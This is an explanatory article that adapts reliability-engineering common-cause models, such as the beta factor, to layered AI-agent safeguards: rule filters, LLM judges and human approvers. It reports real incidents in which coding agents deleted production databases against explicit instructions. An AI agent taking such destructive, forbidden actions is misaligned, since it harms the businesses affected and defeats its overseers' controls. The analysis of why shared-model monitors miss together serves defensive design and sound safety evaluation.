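# Common-cause failure models for language-model safeguard stacks: the beta factor and how to set it

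## What a common-cause failure is, and why it matters when one model fills several roles

A common-cause failure occurs when two or more safeguards fail on the same occasion for the same reason. The term comes from reliability engineering, which estimates how often machines and safety systems fail. Engineers install backups so that one fault cannot disable a plant, but a common-cause failure takes out both the main system and its backup. Nuclear engineers began quantifying the problem in the 1970s, and their simplest tool, the beta factor, is still widely used.

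The problem now arises with AI agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and call online services on a user's behalf. Companies that use such agents often put several checks between what an agent proposes and what happens. Some of those checks are themselves language models, and some use the same model as the agent. A model that misjudges an action when proposing it may well misjudge it again when checking it. Any risk estimate that treats the checks as independent will then be too low, possibly by a lot.

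### An agent proposes to delete a database

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its cloud bill. The agent finds a large database with little traffic, mistakes it for a leftover test copy and proposes a command to delete it. It is actually the live production database, which holds the customers' records.

The command must pass four checks. The first is a *rule layer*, a check made of fixed rules with no language model, which compares the command with a list of forbidden patterns. The second is a *judge*, a language model that reads a proposed action and gives a verdict on it. This judge runs on the agent's own base model, the trained network underneath the product. The third is another judge, which runs on a model from a different developer. The fourth is an employee who approves or refuses the action after reading the agent's summary of the command instead of the command itself. A *safeguard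 stack* is the set of checks that a proposed action must pass before the system carries it out, and each check is a *layer*.

Each layer has weaknesses of its own. The rule list may cover the usual delete statement but omit the equivalent call to the cloud provider, and the employee may be in a hurry. But suppose the database has a misleading name, and the agent's model mistakes it for a test copy. The judge runs on the same model, makes the same mistake and approves the command. The same model also writes the summary, which describes the removal of a disused test copy, so the employee has no reason to object. One misreading has defeated two of the four layers, the judge and the employee.

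Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding platform Replit had wiped a live database during a code freeze, when nobody should have changed the production system. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of a small software company, PocketOS, with a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reported that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. That safeguard had almost no independence from the agent, because it relied on the same model that issued the command.

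### Why multiplying miss rates misleads

A layer *misses* when it fails to stop a dangerous action, and its *miss rate* (p) is the share of dangerous actions it misses. Blocking too many harmless actions is a separate problem and does not affect p. The *joint miss rate* (J) is the share of dangerous actions that all the layers under discussion miss. J is the number the company needs, because a dangerous action does no damage if even one layer stops it.

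If 1,000 dangerous actions are checked by two layers that each miss 10%, the first layer misses 100. If the layers are independent, a miss by the first does not change the odds of a miss by the second, so the second misses 10% of those 100. Ten actions get through, a joint miss rate of 1%. If the layers always fail together, the second misses all 100, so the joint miss rate is 10% and the second layer adds no protection.

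| How the two layers' misses relate | Of the first layer's 100 misses, the second also misses | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0 | 0% |
| They are independent | 10 | 1% |
| They partly coincide | 40 | 4% |
| They always coincide | 100 | 10% |

The case in the top row is possible because two layers can have complementary strengths, with each catching exactly what the other lets through. The reliability engineer Marvin Rausand allows for such negative dependence in his lecture slides *Common Cause Failures*, but he treats positive dependence as the kind that usually matters in risk analysis.

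In every row, J equals the first layer's miss rate times the second layer's miss rate *on the actions that the first missed*. Multiplying miss rates is therefore correct when the second rate is measured on those actions. But a team that tests each layer separately, on the full set of dangerous actions, learns that the second layer misses 10% of the full set. It then applies that figure to the actions the first layer missed, a much smaller set that is probably harder to catch.

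The error from assuming independence grows with the number of layers. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, as often as a single technique would. They conclude that a technique that fails in different circumstances from the rest can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails in the same circumstances. In the two-layer example, a second layer that misses 20% of dangerous actions independently of the first reduces the joint miss rate to 2%, while one that misses only 10% but shares 40 of the first layer's 100 misses reduces it only to 4%.

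### Two pumps, one mistake

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps a database of common-cause failures at American reactors. The NRC's *Common-Cause Failure Event Insights*, a 2003 volume on pumps, describes a test in which both pumps in an auxiliary feedwater system failed to start. This system sends water to a reactor's steam generators when the normal supply stops. Neither pump had power because staff had not fully seated the circuit breakers in their housings. A second pump protects a plant if the first breaks down, but not if people prepare both pumps in the same wrong way.

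Another entry is closer to the case of a shared model. Two pumps in a system that removes leftover heat from a reactor ran with dangerously hot bearings because the oil in both was too thick. The NRC traced the choice of oil to inadequate design information from the vendor. This one fault affected every pump that the vendor's documents covered, without anyone at the plant having to make a separate error for each pump.

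Rausand splits a shared cause into two parts. The *root cause* explains why an item failed, and the *coupling factor* explains why the same cause made several items fail. For the two pumps, the root cause was the thick oil and the coupling factor was the common vendor information. In the database example, the root cause is a misread name, and the coupling factor is the use of the same base model to propose, judge and summarize the command.

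The NRC's 1989 handbook, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, counts an event as common-cause only if two or more components are in a failed state at the same time, or within a short interval, as a direct result of a shared cause. It excludes cascades, in which one component's failure causes the next one's, because analysts can normally model those links explicitly. If the employee approves the deletion because the screen shows that a judge has already passed it, the failure cascades from judge to employee. If the employee never sees the judge's verdict, and approves because the summary repeats the error that also misled the judge, the two misses have a common cause. The database is deleted either way, but hiding the verdict would prevent only the cascade.

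Rausand defines the beta factor (β) as the fraction of all an item's failures that are common-cause failures. For a safeguard stack, β is the share of a layer's misses that come from a cause that defeats every layer exposed to it. Suppose two layers each miss 100 of the same 1,000 dangerous actions, and 30 of each layer's misses come from a misreading that defeats both. Then β is 0.3. The 30 shared misses alone put the joint miss rate at 3%, three times the 1% obtained by multiplying the two layers' miss rates, and coincidence adds a few more joint misses. Testing one layer by itself cannot reveal β, because that layer's record doesn't show which misses are shared.

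### Where the beta factor came from

K. N. Fleming developed the beta factor. *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, a paper from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and a contractor, dates it to 1975, the year usually cited, but Fleming's report *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* is dated 1974. The method was timely because in 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, a major attempt to calculate the accident risk of American nuclear plants. The study recognized that "common mode" failures could defeat redundant equipment, but its method of quantifying them convinced few people. The NASA paper quotes Joel Yellin of the Rand Corporation, who called the validity of the procedure "extremely weak".

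According to the 1989 NRC handbook, Fleming's model was the first that practical risk studies applied to common-cause events. It appealed to analysts largely because the data it required were easy to get. An analyst needed a component's total failure rate, which generic sources generally supplied, and one further number, β. Estimating β did not explicitly require a count of how often the equipment had worked, which plants generally could not supply. The value of β also varied little between widely different types of component, so an analyst with no data on a particular valve could use a value from elsewhere with some confidence.

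The NRC's interest in common-cause failures came from operating experience. Its 2018 *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* reports that this experience had led to the conclusion that such failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems, which the NRC found unsurprising because they defeat the redundancy designers build in. A risk assessment that left them out would overstate a plant's protection. The beta-factor model also spread beyond nuclear power. Rausand lists it as a preferred model in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, and as the most commonly used common-cause model.

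Some of these reasons apply to safeguard stacks better than others. Needing only one extra number is as convenient for a software company as for a power plant. But the finding that β is similar across components comes from pumps, valves and the like, so it doesn't justify using one of their values for a pair of language models.

### How a language-model layer differs from a pump

Idaho National Laboratory's *Pump Insights* covers 274 common-cause events at American plants from 1980 to 2000. Of these, 62 were complete failures, meaning that every pump in the group failed completely and at nearly the same time. Wear and other internal causes account for 108 of the 274 events, more than any other category, but none of these was a complete failure. Parts degrade gradually and at different speeds, so routine tests tend to find the problem before every pump has failed. Human error accounts for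 56 events, and almost half of those were complete failures. Design and installation faults account for 17 more complete failures. The laboratory concludes that tests may work well against wear and less well against errors of design and operation.

The database holds only events already classed as common-cause, so these shares are not beta factors; calculating a beta factor also requires the failures that affected one pump alone. The shares do suggest where a language model's failures would fit. A model used as a judge does not wear out, so when it misses something, the cause is how its developer trained it, how the company instructed it or what it had to read. In a power plant, those would count as faults of design and operation, the two categories behind most of the complete pump failures. This is only an analogy, but it gives no reason to expect that copies of a judge will fail one at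 a time.

Hardware and software failures also differ in timing. In *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory paper on digital controls for reactors, Wyman and Johnson observe that common-mode hardware failures are often spread out in time, which has helped existing systems cope with them. They warn that identical software in identical redundant systems could fail simultaneously. When one pump overheats, staff have a chance to check the second. They have no such chance when a judge model wrongly approves the deletion of a production database, because the other layers face the same command within seconds.

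A language model fails on particular inputs. A pump receives much the same demand every time, to start and keep running, and its failure rate describes how often it fails to do so. A judge, by contrast, evaluates a different command each time. It may block a thousand crude deletions but pass one with a misleading name, then pass that one again on every later attempt. Its miss rate therefore depends on the set of cases as well as on the judge. A judge that misses 10% of one collection of dangerous commands could miss 2% of another and half of a third. For judges, "the same occasion" in the definition of a common-cause failure therefore means the same proposed action.

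Copies of a model are more prone to common-cause failure than pumps from the same factory. Each pump has its own bearings and history, but the copies share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. If two copies receive the same text and choose words without randomness, the second will repeat the first one's verdict, barring small numerical differences. β is then 1, and the second copy adds no protection.

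The judge in the database example is a less extreme case. It shares the agent's weights, but it has different instructions, has not spent an hour working to lower a cloud bill, and has to decide whether a command is safe rather than what to do next, so it may well catch errors that the agent made. The judge from another developer has different weights, but it may have been trained on much of the same text, and it reads the same misleading name. These descriptions are not enough to determine β, which could be small for one pair of layers and close to 1 for another.

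A software company can collect data on shared failures much faster than a power plant can. The 274 pump events took 21 years to accumulate at about a hundred reactors. In a day, a company can show thousands of dangerous commands to all its judges, without executing any, and count how often the judges miss the same ones. It is much harder to establish whether those commands resemble the one that will eventually get through.

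So far, published work gives reasons to worry about common-cause failures but little help in setting β. Dung and Mai examined seven AI safety techniques and seven ways they can fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure modes. Their analysis is theoretical, mainly concerns methods of training models rather than checks on individual actions, and doesn't estimate β. The company with the database therefore still has to decide how far above the product of its layers' miss rates to set the joint miss rate, and what evidence could justify that number.

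## Listing what the layers of a stack share

A beta factor applies to one group of layers and one kind of failure, so an analyst has to specify both before looking for a value. The company whose agent proposed deleting a live database must first state the event the stack should prevent, then list what each pair of layers shares.

### The event and what counts as stopping it

The event should be narrow enough for two people to agree on whether it happened. For example, "the agent proposes a command that would destroy production data, and the command runs" is clear enough to count, but "the agent causes harm" is too vague.

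A layer stops this event if it blocks the command before the command runs. An alert that reaches an engineer five minutes later may limit the damage, but it still counts as a miss. A judge's timeout is also a miss if the system then runs the command. If the system instead holds every command until it gets a verdict, the timeout only causes a delay. A deferral passes the action to a human without allowing or blocking it, so it stops nothing until the human decides.

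Engineers draw such an event as a fault tree, which Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, describes as a top-down logic diagram that links an undesired event to its causes. Here the top event is the loss of the database, which requires a dangerous proposal and a miss by all four layers. The possible causes of each layer's miss are drawn below it, and any one of them is enough to produce that miss.

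### What each pair shares

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives a starting list of what an AI system may share with the system that checks it. The list covers model family and version, post-training data, tools and connectors, guardrails, and hosting. It also includes the path data takes to the checker, and errors in the specification, which a software inventory would not show. For a safeguard stack, the list also needs the judges' prompts and the evidence each layer reads.

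Suppose one engineer at the company wrote both the rule list and the prompt for the two judges. One connector, the software that carries proposed commands to the checks, serves the rule layer and both judges. Both judges also read the database's entry in the company's catalogue, and the company reaches both models through one cloud account. The four layers make six pairs.

| Pair of layers | What they share |
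|---|---|
| Rule layer, same-model judge | Connector, author of the specification |
| Rule layer, other developer's judge | Connector, author of the specification |
| Rule layer, employee | Nothing on the list |
| Same-model judge, other developer's judge | Prompt, catalogue entry, connector, cloud account, author of the specification, probably much training text |
| Same-model judge, employee | Base model (which wrote the employee's summary), catalogue entry |
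| Other developer's judge, employee | Catalogue entry (by way of the summary), probably some training text |

The employee's rows are the easiest to get wrong, because this employee relies on the agent's model for the facts. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a human reviewer who redoes a check shares none of an AI system's components, but this employee doesn't redo any checks. If the approval screen showed the command itself and the database's recent traffic, the employee would depend much less on the model.

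A rule layer has no weights to share with the judges, but a connector fault can still affect both. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a provider of verification software that checked 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read only part of the content. For 74 of the 82, the tool stopped reading at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit. If the company's connector cuts off long scripts in the same way, a delete command after the cutoff will reach neither the rule layer nor the judges.

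The list should describe what is actually running. A package can silently load fewer rules than its name and version suggest, and two judges sold under different brands may use the same base model. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* similarly warns that diesel generators from different manufacturers may have the same design. Ghanem and Al-Bander hold that "unknown is not independent", so when a vendor won't disclose its model, they grade the checker no higher than the second-lowest of their four grades of independence.

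The list should also cover day-to-day operation. Govardhan Rao examined past railway safety events and found that most of the common-cause failures came from operational problems, although the checklist in IEC 61508 concentrates on design. For a stack, the equivalent questions are who edits the prompts, who updates the rules, and whether one careless release can change several layers at once.

### From shared items to common-cause groups

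Each item in the table is a coupling factor, which does harm only when a root cause acts through it. For example, a shared catalogue entry is harmless if it is accurate. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish remedies that remove root causes from those that weaken the coupling. Removing root causes reduces independent failures as well as shared ones, while separation and diversity weaken the coupling. Correcting the catalogue entry would help every layer that reads it, and probably the agent too. Showing the employee the raw command would leave the entry wrong but give one layer a chance to notice the error.

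A *common-cause group* consists of the layers that one shared cause could defeat together. The company's inventory produces these groups:

| Coupling factor | Layers in the group | A root cause that could defeat them |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's base model | Same-model judge, employee | The model treats low traffic as proof that a database is disused |
| Catalogue entry | Both judges, employee | The entry describes the live database as a test copy |
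| Connector | Rule layer, both judges | The connector cuts off the end of a long script |
| Specification | Rule layer, both judges | The engineer forgot that a call to the cloud provider can also delete a database |
| Judges' prompt | Both judges | The prompt tells the judges to trust the agent's stated purpose |
| Cloud account | Both judges | An outage silences both judges, and the system runs commands without a verdict |

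No single cause in this table defeats all four layers, so one beta factor would not describe the whole stack accurately. But two causes together can defeat all four. A connector fault removes the rule layer and both judges, which leaves the employee with only a summary that may be wrong.

The same-model judge belongs to all six groups. Nuclear engineers have also had to model components that belong to more than one group. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) analyses an automatic reactor shutdown system with eight identical processors, two in each of four divisions. Each division has its own sensors. All eight processors run the same software, so one defect could make them all fail. But a defect does nothing until some input triggers it, and an unusual reading from one division's sensors might trigger it only in that division's pair. Each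 processor therefore belongs to a group of eight and a group of two.

Shorthill and colleagues estimate that about 43% of a processor's software failures would affect all eight processors, 57% would affect only its own pair, and about 0.3% would affect it alone. These figures come from a scoring scheme and an assumption that the software has no diversity, not from observed failures. The grouping is still useful for judges, because copies of a model that read different evidence resemble processors in different divisions. The same reactor system also has processors that all receive identical inputs. Shorthill and colleagues used only one group for the software failures of these processors, because nothing distinguished one division's processors from another's.

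Overlapping groups can inflate a risk estimate. The NRC found plant models that placed the same emergency diesel generators in several groups. At one site, five generators appeared in seven groups. Common-cause models often allow any subset of a group to fail, so the loss of the same two generators can be counted in more than one group. The NRC recommends a single group in most such cases. Shorthill and colleagues keep the overlap but assume that a group's shared cause always defeats every member. A failure of exactly two layers then counts only under the group made up of those two. The beta factors of all the groups a layer belongs to must also add up to no more than 1, because they are separate shares of that layer's misses.

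The second approach suits a safeguard stack better, because merging the company's groups would hide the difference between a fault that reaches the employee and one that doesn't. But it requires someone to assign each shared miss to one cause, and that choice will sometimes be arbitrary when a miss has two contributing causes.

### Causes with their own event, and the beta factor for the rest

Some of these causes can go directly into the fault tree. In lecture slides on dependent failures, Zio (2025) distinguishes *explicit* methods, which put specific root causes into the tree, from *implicit* methods, which use a parameter for multiple failures with no clear root cause. The beta factor is an implicit method.

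Rausand and Lundteigen illustrate the difference with two pressure sensors that both fail to report high pressure. In the explicit version, the tree includes a blocked pipe connection shared by the sensors and a calibration error that affects both. In the implicit version, a single event labelled "common-cause failure" covers anything that could make both fail together. They suggest using the explicit version where data support it.

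For the company, a cloud outage meets that test because the provider publishes its downtime. The connector's cut-off also meets it, since the company can count how many scripts exceed the limit. A wrong catalogue entry meets it if someone can check a sample of entries against the databases they describe. (False entries planted by an attacker are a different problem, because past frequencies are a poor guide to what the attacker will do next.) The base model's tendency to misread a situation and the engineer's unknown oversights have no such records, so they stay in the beta factor.

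Once a cause has its own event, the beta factor must exclude the misses it produces. Suppose the earlier figures apply to the two judges, so that each misses 100 of 1,000 dangerous actions, 30 of those misses are shared, and β is 0.3. An investigation finds that wrong catalogue entries caused 20 of the 30, and the company adds an event for them with a probability of 2%. If it also keeps β at 0.3 and the miss rate at 10%, its estimate of shared misses rises from 30 to 50 because it counts the 20 catalogue misses twice.

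Reducing the miss rate without also reducing β does not fix this. Removing the 20 catalogue errors leaves each judge with 80 misses, and a β of 0.3 makes 24 of those shared, for a total of 44 with the catalogue errors. Only 10 of the 80 are actually shared, so the correct β for the remainder is 10/80, or 0.125, which brings the total back to 30. A company is likely to make the same mistake if it takes β from a published source and adds its own events, because the published figure may already include outages and bad documents.

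The explicit event doesn't change the total, but it lets the company see that accurate catalogue entries would remove two-thirds of the judges' shared misses. The company can also add the employee to that event without assuming that the employee shares the judges' other weaknesses.

Failures of the shared components can also be double counted. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that each component can cause a shared miss independently of the others. If the base model does so in 4% of cases and the prompt in 3%, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (0.96 × 0.97), or about 6.9%. But if the prompt causes shared misses only on commands that the model already misreads, the true figure is 4%. They acknowledge that their method overstates the risk in such cases, and that nobody can yet estimate the rates for individual components. A long inventory alone is therefore not a reason to set a large β.

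### Why the agent is not a layer

The agent's error rate determines how often the stack has a dangerous action to stop, so the agent does not count as one of the stack's layers, even though it usually avoids destructive commands. If the agent proposes 20 dangerous actions a year and the joint miss rate is 3%, the company should expect 0.6 of them to run each year. An instruction not to run destructive commands, like the one PocketOS's agent had, may reduce the number of dangerous actions proposed, but it does not change the joint miss rate.

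This affects how the company should test the same-model judge. An engineer-written test set measures how often the judge misses the dangerous commands that engineers think of. In use, the judge sees dangerous commands that its own base model treated as reasonable. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how large the difference in miss rates could be, assuming that the agent and a checker from the same model family each err in 10% of cases and that 90% of those errors have a shared cause.

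Over 1,000 cases, the agent makes 100 errors. The checker misses 90 of them because of the shared cause and catches nearly all of the other ten. It catches 9.9% of the agent's errors, although it would catch 90% of errors in a general test. The 90% shared portion is an assumption, and a judge with different instructions may do much better, but a general test could not show whether it does. The company needs to collect dangerous commands that the agent itself proposed, in trials where no command can run, and measure the judge's miss rate on those.

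The frequency of each explicit event should also be measured among the agent's dangerous proposals. Perhaps only 1% of the company's catalogue entries are wrong, but because wrong entries lead the agent to propose bad deletions, they may be behind 20% of its dangerous proposals. The tree should use the 20% figure. A cloud outage has no obvious connection with the agent's mistakes, so the provider's ordinary downtime figure will do.

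### Misses need every layer to fail, false alarms only one

The arithmetic reverses for harmless commands because one layer's block is enough to stop any command, harmless or dangerous. Govardhan Rao explains that a parallel system works as long as one component works, while a series system fails as soon as one component fails. The stack is therefore a parallel system when it has to stop a dangerous command and a series system when it has to let a harmless one through.

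If each of the four layers wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions and the layers err independently, the stack blocks 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, of them. If their false alarms always coincide, it blocks only 5%. Dependence between layers increases joint misses but reduces the total number of false alarms. Replacing the same-model judge with a more independent one could therefore make the company safer but annoy its employees by blocking more harmless actions.

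Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to report false alarms alongside detection, because a checker can catch every fault by flagging everything. The company also needs separate common-cause groups for false alarms, and it cannot reuse a β estimated from misses for them. For example, a catalogue entry that describes a live database as a test copy can make both judges approve a dangerous deletion, but it gives them no reason to block a harmless one.

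## The beta-factor, multiple Greek letter and related models

Once the company has defined its common-cause groups, it needs a formula to calculate each group's joint miss rate from the miss rates of its individual layers. The simplest formula has one extra parameter and suits two similar layers. Groups of three or more often need more parameters, because a shared cause may defeat only some of the layers.

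### Two similar layers

Suppose that the company's two judges have the same miss rate, p. In the *common-shock model*, a shared cause is at work with probability c, and both judges then miss. On all other dangerous actions each judge misses with probability q, independently of the other. A single judge's miss rate is therefore

p = c + (1 − c)q

Both judges miss if the shared cause is at work, or if it is absent and both happen to miss anyway:

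J = c + (1 − c)q²

The beta factor is the shared part of one judge's misses:

β = c/p

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the same equations to an AI agent and its auditor. In the earlier example, each judge missed 100 of 1,000 dangerous actions, and 30 of those misses had a shared cause, so c is 0.03 and q is 0.07/0.97, or about 0.072. J, the probability that both judges miss an action, is then 3.5%, or 35 joint misses, of which 30 have a shared cause and five are coincidental.

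More often the company will know J from a test and want β. Moving c to the left-hand side gives p − c = (1 − c)q and J − c = (1 − c)q². Squaring the first of these shows that (p − c)² = (1 − c)(J − c). The c² terms cancel, which leaves

c = (J − p²)/(1 − 2p + J)

The top line is how much J exceeds the value it would have if the judges were independent, and the bottom line is the share of dangerous actions that both judges catch.

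If p = 0.10 and J = 0.04, then in 1,000 cases each judge misses 100, and 40 of those are missed by both. This gives c = 0.03/0.84, or about 0.036, with β about 0.36 and q about 0.067. About 36 of the 40 joint misses come from the shared cause, and the other four are coincidences. Estimating β by dividing 40 by 100 would give 0.4, which is slightly too high because it counts the coincidences as shared-cause misses. This error grows as miss rates rise. For two independent judges that each miss 30% of cases, the same method would give a β of 0.3, when the true value is zero.

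Studies of language models often report a correlation instead of β. The *miss correlation* (φ) is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two layers' misses, with a miss scored 1 and a catch scored 0. The covariance of two such scores is J − p₁p₂, and each score has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

J = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This identity holds whatever causes the misses. Getting from φ to β does require the common-shock model. For two layers with the same miss rate, the equations above give q = p(1 − φ), and therefore

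β = φ/(1 − p(1 − φ))

In the example, φ is 0.03/0.09, or one third, and β is 0.36. When φ is positive, β is at least as large as φ, and the two are almost equal when misses are rare.

The size of the correction for a given φ depends on the miss rate p. Dividing the identity by p² gives the ratio of J to the independent estimate, 1 + φ(1 − p)/p. With φ at one third, that ratio is 1.8 for judges that miss 30% of dangerous actions, 4 for judges that miss 10%, and 17 for judges that miss 2%. As judges improve, the independent estimate therefore understates J by a larger factor, unless their misses also become less correlated.

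β can mislead an analyst when the company removes a shared cause. Rausand criticizes the beta-factor model because analysts usually keep the total failure rate constant, so that a lower β automatically means more independent failures. Suppose that a better prompt halves c in the example. The judges' other misses should stay as they were, with q at 0.067, which lowers p to 8.3% and J to 2.2%. An analyst who halves β but leaves p at 10% gets a J of 2.5%. The C-factor model avoids this by expressing shared failures as a fraction of independent failures instead of all failures. The company can do the same by recording c and q and recalculating p after each change.

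### Adding more copies

With k similar layers, the common-shock formula becomes

J = c + (1 − c)qᵏ

The second term shrinks quickly as k grows, but the first doesn't change. These are the joint miss rates for the judges in the example:

| Number of judges | If independent | With β = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.00% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.60% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.57% |
| Any larger number | Falls towards 0% | Never below 3.57% |

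The second judge catches 60% of what the first misses, the third catches only a tenth of what remains, and the fourth catches less than 1% of what remains after that. As more copies are added, the joint miss rate falls towards c = βp but never below it.

A fully independent second judge would do better than the copies unless it were quite bad. Ghanem and Al-Bander prove that one independent reviewer beats any number of reviewers with a shared cause whenever the product of the two miss rates is below c. Here a second judge that missed 35% of dangerous actions would give a joint miss rate of 3.5%, slightly better than any number of copies that each miss 10%. They concede that full independence is an ideal that none of the AI reviewers in their calculations reached. They also treat a floor calculated from pairs of judges as an upper bound on the true floor, since the joint miss rate may keep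 falling as more judges are added if the judges are merely missing the same hard cases.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also use the *effective number of votes*, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as a correlated panel. For n judges it is

n/(1 + (n − 1)φ)

They apply it to a panel of nine language-model judges that earlier research had found to be worth about two independent votes. That implies a φ of about 0.44. If each judge misses 10%, β is about 0.46 and c about 0.046.

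Under the common-shock model, all nine judges miss together 4.6% of the time, compared with 1% for two independent judges, even though the panel is worth two votes. The effective number of votes measures how much the panel's average verdict varies, so it is the wrong value for k in a formula for joint misses.

### When a shared cause defeats only some of the layers

In the beta-factor model, as Rausand explains, a failure affects either one component or the whole group. Suppose that the company adds a third judge and tests all three on 1,000 dangerous actions. Each misses 100, in this pattern:

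| Judges that miss the action | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| None | 770 |
| Exactly one | 180 (60 for each judge) |
| Exactly two | 30 (10 for each pair) |
| All three | 20 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every joint miss has a shared cause. The joint miss rate for all three judges is then 2%, and several models can represent it.

The *multiple Greek letter model* adds a parameter for each further layer. β becomes the share of a layer's misses that at least one other layer shares. γ is the proportion of those shared misses that extend to at least a third layer, and δ is the proportion of those that extend to a fourth. Each judge shares 40 of its 100 misses with another judge, so β is 0.4. Of those 40, 20 extend to all three judges, so γ is 0.5. The formulas are:

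| Layers that miss for a shared cause | Group of three | Group of four |
|---|---|---|
| One particular pair and no others | β(1 − γ)p/2 | β(1 − γ)p/3 |
| One particular trio and no others | – | βγ(1 − δ)p/3 |
| All of them | βγp | βγδp |

Each divisor is the number of ways a layer can share a miss with a given number of other layers. In a group of four, for example, a miss that affects exactly two layers could involve a given layer and any one of the other three. For the three judges, βγp is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.10, or 2%. Using β alone would overstate this as 4%, because it treats every shared miss as one that defeats all three. If γ and δ are both 1, the model reduces to the beta-factor model.

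If the company estimates β and γ by investigating causes instead of counting joint misses, it must add the probability of coincidental joint misses, such as a shared miss by two judges that coincides with an unrelated miss by the third. At these miss rates, coincidences would raise the joint miss rate from 2% to about 2.2%. They matter much less for pumps, which fail far less often than one time in ten.

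Published definitions of γ also differ. *An Enhanced Vesely Approach for Common Cause Failure Analysis* (Nero, 2025) describes γ as the probability that a common-cause failure affects exactly two channels, whereas γ as defined above covers failures that affect more than two. A company that confused these definitions would use a low value where it needed a high one.

The *alpha-factor model* starts from events instead of layers. Here an event is an action that at least one judge misses, and αₖ is the share of events in which exactly k judges miss. The test produced 230 events, so α₁ is 0.78, α₂ is 0.13 and α₃ is 0.087. For a group of m layers that all check the same actions, Rausand's formula for the probability that all of them miss is

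J = mαₘp/(α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ)

For the three judges this comes to 0.26 × 0.10/1.30, which is again 2%. The denominator is needed because a triple miss is one event but appears in three judges' records. The 20 triple misses are 8.7% of events but 20% of each judge's misses. Multiplying α₃ by p would give 0.87%, less than half the true figure.

American nuclear plants mostly use the alpha-factor or multiple Greek letter model in their risk assessments. The NRC's 1989 handbook and a later NRC guide, NUREG/CR-5485, are the standard references. An analyst can estimate the alpha factors from failure records alone, as with β.

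A company that runs its own tests knows how many actions the judges checked, so it can use the simpler *basic parameter model*, which gives each combination of layers its own probability. The estimate for all three judges is 20/1,000, or 2%, and the estimate for each pair alone is 10/1,000, or 1%.

The *multiple beta-factor model* asks what happens to the next layer once others have failed. Rausand and Lundteigen credit it to Per Hokstad, who developed it for PDS, a Norwegian method for assessing safety systems. Here β is the probability that a particular second layer misses when one layer has missed, and β₂ is the probability that a third misses when those two have. In the test, β is 30/100 and β₂ is 20/30, so the probability that all three miss is

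J = β₂βp = 0.67 × 0.3 × 0.10 = 2%

If the company had tested the judges only in pairs, it would have to choose β₂ by judgement. The 2013 edition of PDS used 0.5, which would give 1.5% here. For larger groups, the PDS probability of a shared failure of every channel is 0.3βp for four channels, 0.2βp for five and 0.15βp for six. These values are expert judgements about industrial equipment.

The model is also useful if the company changes its voting rule. If it blocks an action only when at least two of the three judges object, a dangerous action gets through whenever at least two judges miss it. The probability of this is (3 − 2β₂)βp, or 5%, compared with 2% when any one judge can block. Rausand and Lundteigen show that the ordinary beta-factor model gives the same contribution from shared causes under either rule, because it assumes that a shared cause always defeats every channel.

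The same test gives several values of β, depending on the model. β is 0.4 in the multiple Greek letter model and 0.3 in the multiple beta-factor model. Fitting the common-shock equations to any two of the judges, which miss 30 actions in common, gives 0.24. A published β is therefore of little use without its definition.

### Shocks that a layer can survive

The models above describe which layers a shared cause defeats. In the *binomial failure rate model*, which Vesely introduced in 1977, a shared cause only puts the layers at risk. Engineers call each occurrence a *shock*. Every layer exposed to a shock has the same probability of failing, independently of the others.

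For judges, let s be the share of dangerous actions on which the shock is present. Let r be each judge's miss rate on those actions, and q its miss rate on the rest. Then p = sr + (1 − s)q, and the probability that k judges all miss is

J = srᵏ + (1 − s)qᵏ

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 dangerous actions involve a database with a misleading name. Each judge misses 30% of those actions and 5% of the other 800, or 100 actions in total. The joint miss rate is 2% for two judges, 0.55% for three and 0.16% for four. The rate has no floor, because each added judge has another chance to catch the actions involving the misleading name. If r were 1, every judge would miss all 200 of those actions, and the formula would reduce to the common-shock model.

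The probability that a channel survives a shock can greatly affect the estimated risk. Rausand and Lundteigen work through a case with three redundant channels, any one of which is enough. A shock occurs on average once in 100,000 hours, and each channel has a 20% chance of failing when it does, so all three fail in 0.8% of shocks. With yearly tests, the average probability that all three channels are down when needed is 0.00037, and shocks account for 0.00035 of that. The beta-factor model would assign each channel the same rate of shock failures but assume that all three always failed together. This would make the contribution from shocks 25 times larger, at about 0.0088.

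The drawback is that the data are hard to collect. Rausand and Lundteigen note that to estimate how often shocks occur, an analyst must also record the shocks that cause no failures. Plant operators have little reason to notice a power surge that every pump survived. A company testing judges can record such shocks if it can recognize them in advance. For example, it knows which 200 commands contain misleading names, including the ones that every judge caught. For causes it discovers only after a miss, the company has the same problem as the plant operators.

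### Choosing a model

| Model | Probability that all layers miss | Data | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
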